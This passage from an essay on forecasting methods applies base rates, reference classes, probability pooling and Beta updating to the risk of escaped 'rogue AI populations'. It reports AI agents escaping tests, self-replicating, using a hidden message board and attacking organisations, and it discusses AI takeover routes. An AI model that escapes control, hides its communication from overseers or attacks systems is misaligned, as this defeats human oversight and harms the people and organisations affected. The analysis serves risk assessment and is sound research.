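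Leaders also apply the same famous case to very different situations. They invoked the failure to stop Hitler at Munich in 1938 during crises over Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, as Levy notes in *Learning and foreign policy*.

It is hard to tell how much historical analogies change minds, because politicians may choose a policy first and find a precedent afterwards. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies shaped decisions in Congress about the Gulf crisis, and its results went against much of the earlier literature. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a historical analogy raised the share who thought a president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned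 justifications, such as the advice of experts, worked about as well.

The effect on predictions seems to be smaller still. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), participants read that the Second World War had resulted either from treating Germany too harshly in 1919 or from appeasing it in 1938. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. Across four experiments, two of them about Iran, the historical lesson shifted predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the shift was about 0.24. Everybody knows relatively little about rogue AI populations, so the effect on forecasters may be closer to the second figure.

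Simply recognizing that a remembered example is unusual may reduce the effect. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports studies in which people recalled a past event before predicting how they would feel about a similar one. People asked for any example recalled events just as unusual as those recalled by people asked for an unusual one, but only the first group made extreme predictions. If this carries over to armed groups, forecasters who think of the Bolsheviks should at least remind themselves that the Bolsheviks were unusual.

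### Testing a warning sign

Studies of famous groups tend to produce lists of warning signs. A trait is a useful warning sign only if it is more common among groups that escalated than among groups that failed.

Suppose that 2% of new groups escalate and the rest fail. Suppose also that 90% of the groups that escalate have some trait in their first year, such as a leader with military experience, and that 60% of the groups that fail have it too. Of 10,000 new groups, 200 will escalate, 180 of them with the trait, and 9,800 will fail, 5,880 of them with the trait. So 180 of the 6,060 groups with the trait will escalate, or about 3%. Finding the trait in a new group should therefore raise the forecast only from 2% to 3%, even though the trait sounds alarming because most groups that escalate have it.

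The same calculation is quicker in odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of escalating groups with the trait) / (share of failed groups with the trait).

Here the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The next table shows how the answer changes with the share of failed groups that have the trait, keeping the base rate at 2% and the share of escalating groups with the trait at 90%.

| Failed groups with the trait | Chance of escalation if a group has it | Chance of escalation if it doesn't |
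|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 48% | 0.2% |

In the 60% row, having the trait multiplies the chance of escalation by about 1.5, while lacking it divides the chance by about four. The absence of a common trait can therefore be a good reason to worry less about a group, even though its presence is only weak evidence that a group will escalate.

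Famous escalations supply the 90% figure, but the 60% figure has to come from failed groups that few people have studied. Poor records of these groups make warning signs look more predictive than they are. Biographers search a famous leader's early life for signs of what came later, but nobody does this for the leader of a group that lasted six weeks. If researchers noticed the trait in only half of the failed groups that had it, they would record 30% instead of 60%, and the estimate would rise from 3% to 6%.

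Adding more signs helps less than it seems to, because traits often go together. Three traits with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the chance from 2% to about 6% if they were independent among both the escalating groups and the failures. But a leader with military experience is more likely to have trained fighters and a supply of weapons, so these three traits together may raise the chance little more than one of them would. According to Rubin and Malone, even a foreign sponsor adds little to a prediction that already includes a group's other features.

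Some apparent warning signs for rogue AI have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Every rogue AI population has, by definition, obtained its own hardware and escaped its developer's control, so these facts can't distinguish the dangerous populations from the rest. Other signs might, but nobody has the figures. For instance, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board before they attacked Hugging Face. To know whether hidden messages are a warning sign, we would need to know how often groups of agents leave them and then attack nobody.

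### Aum Shinrikyo and false reassurance

A famous failure can mislead forecasters in the other direction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had a great deal of money and thousands of followers, including trained scientists. It tried to develop biological weapons and failed. It then made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but a well-made chemical weapon could have killed far more. Police raided the group's buildings within days and arrested its leaders over the following weeks.

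Aum Shinrikyo was a rich organisation with its own scientists, and its failure to kill thousands of people is weak evidence that a rogue AI population renting servers with stolen money would fail too. It is only one case, and choosing it because it failed is selection on the outcome, just as choosing famous escalations is. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that groups with Aum's resources succeed 10% of the time or 50% of the time. The chance of seeing a single group fail is 90% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. After seeing Aum fail, the forecaster should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that such groups succeed half the time.

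How far the case applies to AI depends on why Aum failed. Its sarin was impure, and its members released it crudely, by puncturing bags of liquid on trains. Capable AI systems might make fewer technical mistakes. But they would need people or machines to do the physical work, which might be a bigger obstacle for them than it was for Aum. We can't tell from one failed plot which of these differences matters more.

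Aum failed only by some standards. It never came close to overthrowing the Japanese government, so it does not count as a victorious armed group. But it did carry out a chemical attack in central Tokyo, which would not reassure someone worried about mass poisoning.

### What extreme cases are good for

Extreme cases can distort estimates of how often something happens, but they can still show that it is possible and how it came about. Cortés won with tens of thousands of local allies, and an AI might likewise take over with human allies rather than through a war between robots and humans. Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge. Governments could prepare for that without knowing its probability, for example by ensuring that officials don't all depend on the same AI system.

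A list of winners is also useful for studying what happens after victory. The Bolsheviks stayed in power for more than seventy years, the Taliban lost power in 2001 and regained it twenty years later, and the Islamic State had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria by 2019. Because all three captured a major city, they can't show how often groups do that, but researchers can compare them to find out why some held on longer than others. Whether a list is biased depends on which outcome the researcher wants to explain. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), David Collier and James Mahoney warn that debates about selection bias sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings about this outcome, the dependent variable.

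To learn why a group escalated, researchers can pair it with a similar group that didn't. Lewis did something like this in Uganda when she compared a group that became viable with one that failed. The choice of pairs matters, since Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that some rules for selecting cases identify causes much more reliably than others.

Perhaps the best reason to study extreme cases is that they can account for most of the harm. Suppose that 98 of every 100 rogue AI populations cause $10 million of damage each, while the other two cause $100 billion each. The 98 do $980 million of damage in total, and the two do $200 billion, more than 99% of the damage from all 100. Somebody who studied only typical populations would learn almost nothing about the expected damage. Terrorism is similarly lopsided. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000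 people, far more than most terrorist groups ever kill.

But the expected damage depends on the base rate. If only one population in 100 were extreme, the total would fall by about half.

### Should forecasters use analogies at all?

Barnett, one of the readers who raised the point about disease, has also objected to most of the analogies used in arguments about AI risk. He accepts that analogies can help explain an idea, but says that people treat them as evidence, and that they give the impression of a credible model of how future AI will behave when no such model exists. An opponent can also usually find a rival analogy. If one person compares rogue AI copies to guerrillas, another can compare them to spam, which is a permanent nuisance but has never overthrown a government. Neither comparison helps much in predicting what the copies would do. On this view, people should argue directly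 from how developers train AI systems and how the systems behave in tests.

One reply is that forecasters can't avoid comparisons. Even those who rely on laboratory tests have to assume that AI copies on the open internet will behave like copies in a test, and that defenders will respond as they have to other threats. A forecaster who refuses to name a comparison may still be using one without saying so.

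Reference classes are analogies too, but more systematic ones. Having to count the failures makes it harder to choose cases because they support a particular conclusion, and gives critics something definite to check.

Barnett's objection is strongest against single vivid cases such as Cortés or Aum Shinrikyo. It also partly applies to reference classes, because a forecaster can choose a convenient class and still count every case in it carefully.

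Forecasters can use different comparisons for different parts of the problem, so that no single human group has to resemble a rogue AI population in every respect. Ransomware crews might be the best guide to how long copies of a rogue AI would survive police operations, while AI tests would be a better guide to whether those copies could break into a power grid.

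## Combining the classes into a stated forecast

Some critics think that nobody should attach a percentage to AI risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are guesses that governments mistake for measurements. They say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, calculations from a trusted theory, or a good track record, but that none of these works for extinction.

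Narayanan and Kapoor think choosing a reference class is harder for AI than for other events, but they call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind". A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Political events are harder. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so a forecaster asking whether Greece would leave could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that these provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

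A forecast about rogue AI populations is narrower. It starts after somebody has lost control, and it concerns harm to a state, not the end of humanity. That makes it more like the Greek question, though still harder, because no past member of any proposed class was software that copies itself. The example below shows this difficulty, with base rates that run from 1.3% to 25% depending on the class, a factor of 19, compared with the 20% that the insurer had to worry about.

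Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records uses two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a risk of one in a million becomes 1%. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average penalty for being too high is only

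0.01³/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

If the two forecasters answer different questions, each must answer about a trillion before a difference that small can be distinguished from luck. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 80,000 are enough, of which only about 800 would concern the rare events that matter. Even those 800 would take a long time to collect and settle, and skill at answering them might not carry over to AI.

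The problem is much milder for the disagreement between 1.3% and 25%, which a fairly small number of cases would settle. If 20 independent rogue AI populations formed and none escalated, the 25% estimate would be hard to defend, because the chance of that result would be only 0.3% under that estimate, compared with 77% under the 1.3% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using such numbers in policy. They don't mind researchers making forecasts, but they think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify. A reader replied that a government that can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restrictions. Better data on armed groups wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences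 of a mistake. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risks, and forecasters can help by working out how wide the range is.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that comparison classes help comes from forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of an hour or less that taught them, among other things, to start from comparison classes. Over four years, trained volunteers who worked alone scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones.

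The course taught several habits at once, so its success doesn't show that comparison classes were responsible. In the first year the team also tested a different course, about questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, and it helped about as much. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used, and those who ticked the box for comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive", since people don't reliably report their own reasoning.

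Karvetski and colleagues studied the forecasters' written explanations. One 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The researchers trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class, as the second forecaster did, and had it score tens of thousands of others from 0 to 1.

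Forecasters with higher scores were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers and 0.32 in four years of the Good Judgment Project's data, where no other feature of the explanations predicted accuracy better. The scores account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first group and about 10% in the second.

The relationship is real but modest, and part of it may reflect effort. The program searches for words such as "average", "data" and "year", and in the first group longer explanations scored much higher. Length can't explain the whole relationship, because comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did. But once Karvetski and colleagues allowed for length, training raised the comparison-class score by only 0.02, which is too little for comparison classes to explain most of the course's benefit. They also found that accurate forecasters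 wrote more about considerations that pointed the other way.

Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average, and many had an obvious set of past cases. The tournaments therefore support starting from a base rate when a decent one exists, but they don't show how much a base rate helps when forecasters disagree about which past cases count.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried the method on the very question that Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't answer. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected reference classes for what might happen after someone builds superhuman artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He gave the most weight to what happened to other species when a much more intelligent one appeared, the next most to other things that people have said could wipe out humanity, and far less to the rest. These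 are his estimates of the chance of human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Class | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 0–67% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0–0.06% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6–6.3% |
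| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0–0.1% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% | Almost 0–59% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.03% | |

(The geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the highest estimate it averages, which is impossible, so at least one figure in that row is wrong.)

The overall estimate is either 3.75% or 0.03%, depending on how he averages the same classes. In his summary, he puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. He also estimates that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources, based partly on the share that governments and companies control now. That isn't necessarily a disaster, since people might still decide what the AI systems do with the resources.

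The estimate from the species class depends heavily on the denominator. About half of the world's large animal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has wiped out any species. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

The class of threatening inventions has the same problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to half an extinction in one imaginary case. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 80. He made estimates for individual inventions and for broad categories, so a forecaster can change the answer tenfold by grouping inventions into categories. The record also has survivorship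 bias, because nobody would be left to record an invention that had killed everyone.

Freitas-Groff anticipates the objection that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone has to rely on to get a high or low number. In his table, people who worry most about extinction have to rely on animals as a reference class. This seems a good reason to list the classes, but a weaker reason to trust the final average, which depends on weights he set by intuition.

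None of his classes consists of armed groups. Most of his estimates also cover everything from the arrival of superhuman AI to extinction, so they can't be compared directly with the chance that a rogue AI population that has already formed will threaten a state.

### Several outside views

David Manheim, in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), points out that every reference class depends on a model of how the world works. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look at North Korean men of his age, while a political scientist might look at dictators. Narrowing the second class to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme leaves Kim as its only member. Manheim, who has been called a superforecaster for his tournament results, recommends consulting several models.

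In the discussion that followed, he doubted that better weights were the answer, and said the choice of class mattered less once he had a model. For example, no set of other companies was much use for predicting Tesla's share price. But if share prices move more or less at random, the useful base rate is how much they usually move, which can be estimated from options prices.

A model of rogue AI like the growth equation given earlier would need separate base rates for how much a copy can earn, how often defenders find a copy and how much hardware is available. Data on botnets and ransomware crews could supply some of these. A forecast built this way would probably be better than an average of victory rates, but nobody yet has most of the numbers. Until someone does, forecasters who want to use several classes will have to pool them.

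### How to pool probabilities

The simplest way to combine several probabilities is to average them. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Convert each probability pᵢ to odds, give it a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and calculate

pooled odds = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × …

To turn the result back into a probability, divide the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds.

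*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who think an event has a 10% and a 1% chance. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. Averaging the log odds combines odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99 into 1 to √(9 × 99), or about 1 to 29.8, which is a probability of 3.2%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds avoids a contradiction that arises with probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 30%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event won't happen is also 30%, but the two results should add up to 100%. Using odds gives 50% for each.

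If new evidence should multiply all the individual odds by the same factor k, it also multiplies the pooled odds by k, because the weights add up to 1. The forecaster can therefore adjust the odds before or after pooling and get the same result. This is convenient here because the corrections for missing failures and for warning signs both multiply the odds.

In one test on 847 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the ordinary average 0.122, where lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching between the two means. But that test combined the opinions of many people, each of whom might know something the others didn't, whereas two reference classes may be incompatible theories about the same thing.

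When exactly one of several theories is right and the forecaster doesn't know which, the ordinary average of their probabilities is correct. For example, if one engineer thinks a bridge has a 99% chance of falling and another thinks the chance is one in a million, everyone should keep off the bridge unless there is a good reason to ignore the first engineer. As the second engineer's estimate gets closer to zero, the geometric mean of odds also falls towards zero, while the average stays near 50%.

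A class with no escalations causes a similar problem. Its odds are zero, so multiplying by them makes the combined odds zero regardless of the other classes. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest estimate. A Beta prior also solves the problem, with the advantage that it distinguishes zero escalations out of five from zero out of 500.

### A first attempt at a forecast

A forecaster estimating the chance that a newly formed rogue AI population will escalate might use three well-known figures. Jones and Libicki found that 4% of recorded terrorist groups achieved their goals. If their list includes every group that succeeded but only 32% of those that failed, correcting for the missing failures lowers the rate to 1.3%. If AI copies count as members, a population of more than 10,000 copies belongs with the largest groups, which won about 25% of the time.

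The odds are 1 to 24, 1 to 75 and 1 to 3. With equal weights,

∛(24 × 75 × 3) ≈ 17.5,

so the pooled odds are 1 to 17.5, which is a probability of 5.4%. The ordinary average is 10.1%.

A figure of 5.4% looks like a careful compromise, but it borrows a lot of assumptions:

| Figure | Source | What the forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 27 of 648 terrorist groups | Achieving a goal, even a limited one, counts as threatening a state, and none of the groups still active in 2006 will win |
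| 32% | The share of Lewis's 83 African armed groups that appear in a different dataset, UCDP/PRIO | The same share applies to failures missing from Jones and Libicki's list, although that list covers other groups and UCDP/PRIO leaves out small conflicts on purpose |
| 25% | At most 30 groups, classed by their peak size | The population will reach that size, and running copies bring whatever made large groups win |
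| 5.4% | Equal weights | All three figures are equally relevant, and they estimate the same thing |

The whole forecast also assumes that software escalates about as often as armed groups do. It has no time limit, because the groups that won took from a few years to several decades.

Equal weights are hard to defend here. Freitas-Groff's rule is to start from equal weights and reduce them for classes that largely repeat one another. The 4% and the 1.3% come from the same list, before and after a correction, so someone who accepts the correction should drop the 4%. The 25% also deserves little weight, because size may only have been a sign of popular support.

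| Weight on 4%, 1.3% and 25% | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| 25%, 25% and 50% (the first two share a weight) | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| 0%, 90% and 10% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0%, 100% and 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In the third row, the theory about size has a weight of only 10% but supplies about two-thirds of the ordinary average. A forecaster who uses ordinary averages should therefore spend most of their effort deciding how much weight to give the highest estimate. They should also write down the weights before calculating anything, to avoid adjusting them until the result feels right.

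The differences grow when there are several populations. If 20 independent populations each have a 1.3% chance of escalating, the chance that at least one does is 23%. It rises to 67% at the pooled 5.4% and to over 99% at 25%.

Someone who thinks that one of the three figures is true, but doesn't know which, should work out the chance under each figure (23%, 56% and over 99%) and average the results, which gives 60% rather than 67%. Using the ordinary average of 10.1% for every population would give 88%, which is far too high because the same base rate applies to all 20 populations. If the low figure is right, it is right for all of them, so they tend to fail together.

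### A better version

The forecaster can fix most of these faults with figures given earlier. The thirty-day test can replace victory as the outcome to forecast. A case meets the test if a government loses an essential service or institution for thirty days. Two classes come reasonably close to this test.

About 2% to 3% of new armed groups of all kinds reach 1,000 battle deaths in a year, after allowing for unrecorded failures. The rough range for ransomware crews on the thirty-day test was 0.7% to 2.2%. Taking 2.5% for the first class and 1.5% for the second, with equal weights, gives pooled odds of about 1 to 51, or a probability of 1.9%.

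The two classes have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. Armed groups fight states, but with people and on land, whereas a rogue AI population would operate on the internet. Ransomware crews operate there too, but hardly any of them want to fight a government. The two rates are close, which is mildly reassuring, but they cover outcomes as different as a thousand battle deaths and a month without a customs system.

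The forecaster then has to adjust for what makes AI unusual. Cheap copying and skill at breaking into computers raise the chance of escalation, while the lack of land and the dependence on other people's hardware lower it. No dataset shows how these balance out, so the size of the adjustment is a judgement. A factor of five in either direction seems a reasonable allowance:

| Adjustment to the odds | Chance per population | Chance that at least one of 20 independent populations escalates |
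|---|---|---|
| Divide by 5 | 0.4% | 8% |
| None | 1.9% | 32% |
| Multiply by 5 | 9% | 85% |

The stated forecast would then be about 2% per population, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 9%. The range represents the uncertainty better than the 2% figure does. Someone who thinks a capable AI could do in a month what takes rebels ten years might want a factor larger than five, and the records of armed groups could not prove them wrong.

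The forecast still needs a time limit. The human rates cover a group's whole life, so a five-year limit should lower the estimate, while the speed of software should raise it. Leaving the figure at 2% assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

### AI incidents as a class of their own

Incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests are the only class here made up of AI systems. The class includes the ten runs at the UK's AI Security Institute that affected real people or organisations, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It also includes three break-ins at real organisations by Anthropic's models during badly configured tests, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. No reported escape in this class left behind a population that could sustain itself.

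These cases are evidence about the chance that an escape turns into a population. They don't bear directly on the 2%, which is the chance that a population escalates once it has formed, because no population formed.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to update an estimate like that. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and a forecaster can think of it as having already seen a populations form and b escapes fail. After n more escapes, of which s become populations, the mean is

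(a + s)/(a + b + n).

Someone who starts with a 5% estimate that an escape will become a population might use Beta(1, 19), which gives that estimate the weight of 20 imaginary escapes. After ten contained escapes, the estimate would fall to 1/30, or 3.3%. If the eleventh escape became a population, it would rise to 2/31, or 6.5%.

The size of the update depends on how firmly the forecaster held the 5%:

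| Prior with a mean of 5% | Worth how many escapes | After ten contained escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 2 | 0.8% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 20 | 3.3% |
| Beta(10, 190) | 200 | 4.8% |

Two forecasters can start with the same prior mean of 5%, see the same ten incidents and reach estimates that differ by a factor of six, without either making a mistake, if one prior is stronger than the other. It therefore helps to know how strong a forecaster's prior was as well as its mean.

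The institute's ten runs may also provide less evidence than ten independent cases would, because they all came from one cyber security challenge and ended when the same staff stepped in. If the correlation between their outcomes were 0.5, they would count as about 1.8 independent cases, and the estimate would fall only from 5% to 4.6%. Reporting also biases the sample toward contained escapes, since developers can't disclose escapes they never noticed.

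Old incidents also become less useful as AI systems improve, because the Beta calculation assumes that every escape had the same chance of success. In Palisade's tests of self-replication, the success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Ten attempts by the earlier models would have had a 54% chance of producing no successes. After ten failures, a forecaster who started from Beta(1, 19) would have estimated the success rate at 3.3%, far too low for the later models.

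One remedy is to count an old incident as a fraction of a new one. If each of ten past escapes counts as a fifth of an escape by a current model, the estimate becomes 1/22, or 4.5%. Choosing the fraction is another judgement the forecaster has to make. Developers may also learn from each escape and improve their defences, in which case old incidents could make the next one look more dangerous than it is.

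Freitas-Groff's reference class, AI systems so far, has a similar weakness. He extrapolated from the frequency of critical AI incidents, which were small and involved weak systems, to the frequency of one that would kill eight billion people, and he described the fit as tenuous and poor.

The estimates from incidents and from armed groups describe successive steps, so the forecaster should multiply them rather than average them. If an escape has a 3.3% chance of becoming a population, and that population has a 1.9% chance of threatening a state, then each escape has about a 0.06% chance of leading to such a threat. For a hundred independent escapes, the chance of at least one such threat is about 6%. The total risk could be far higher if developers had many more escapes than they reported, or if the escapes came from much more capable models.

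### Checking someone else's forecast

Most of the ways in which a forecast like this goes wrong are visible from outside, if the forecaster has shown the working. These questions should expose the worst problems:

- Is the percentage for one population or for at least one of many? Over how many years, and starting when?
- Did the forecaster treat each copy as a case, or each group of copies that share money, tools or instructions?
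- Does the class include groups that failed early, and what did the forecaster assume about those that nobody recorded?
- Is the outcome in the class the same as the outcome in the forecast? Surviving, winning a limited concession and threatening a state have very different base rates.
- What happens to the answer without the highest class, or with a different kind of average?
- Are any of the classes the same data counted twice, or successive steps that the forecaster should have multiplied?
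- Which of the adjustments for AI come from data, and which are guesses?
- What would the forecaster say if the next five populations died out within a month? Someone who can't answer probably hasn't decided how much the base rate is worth.
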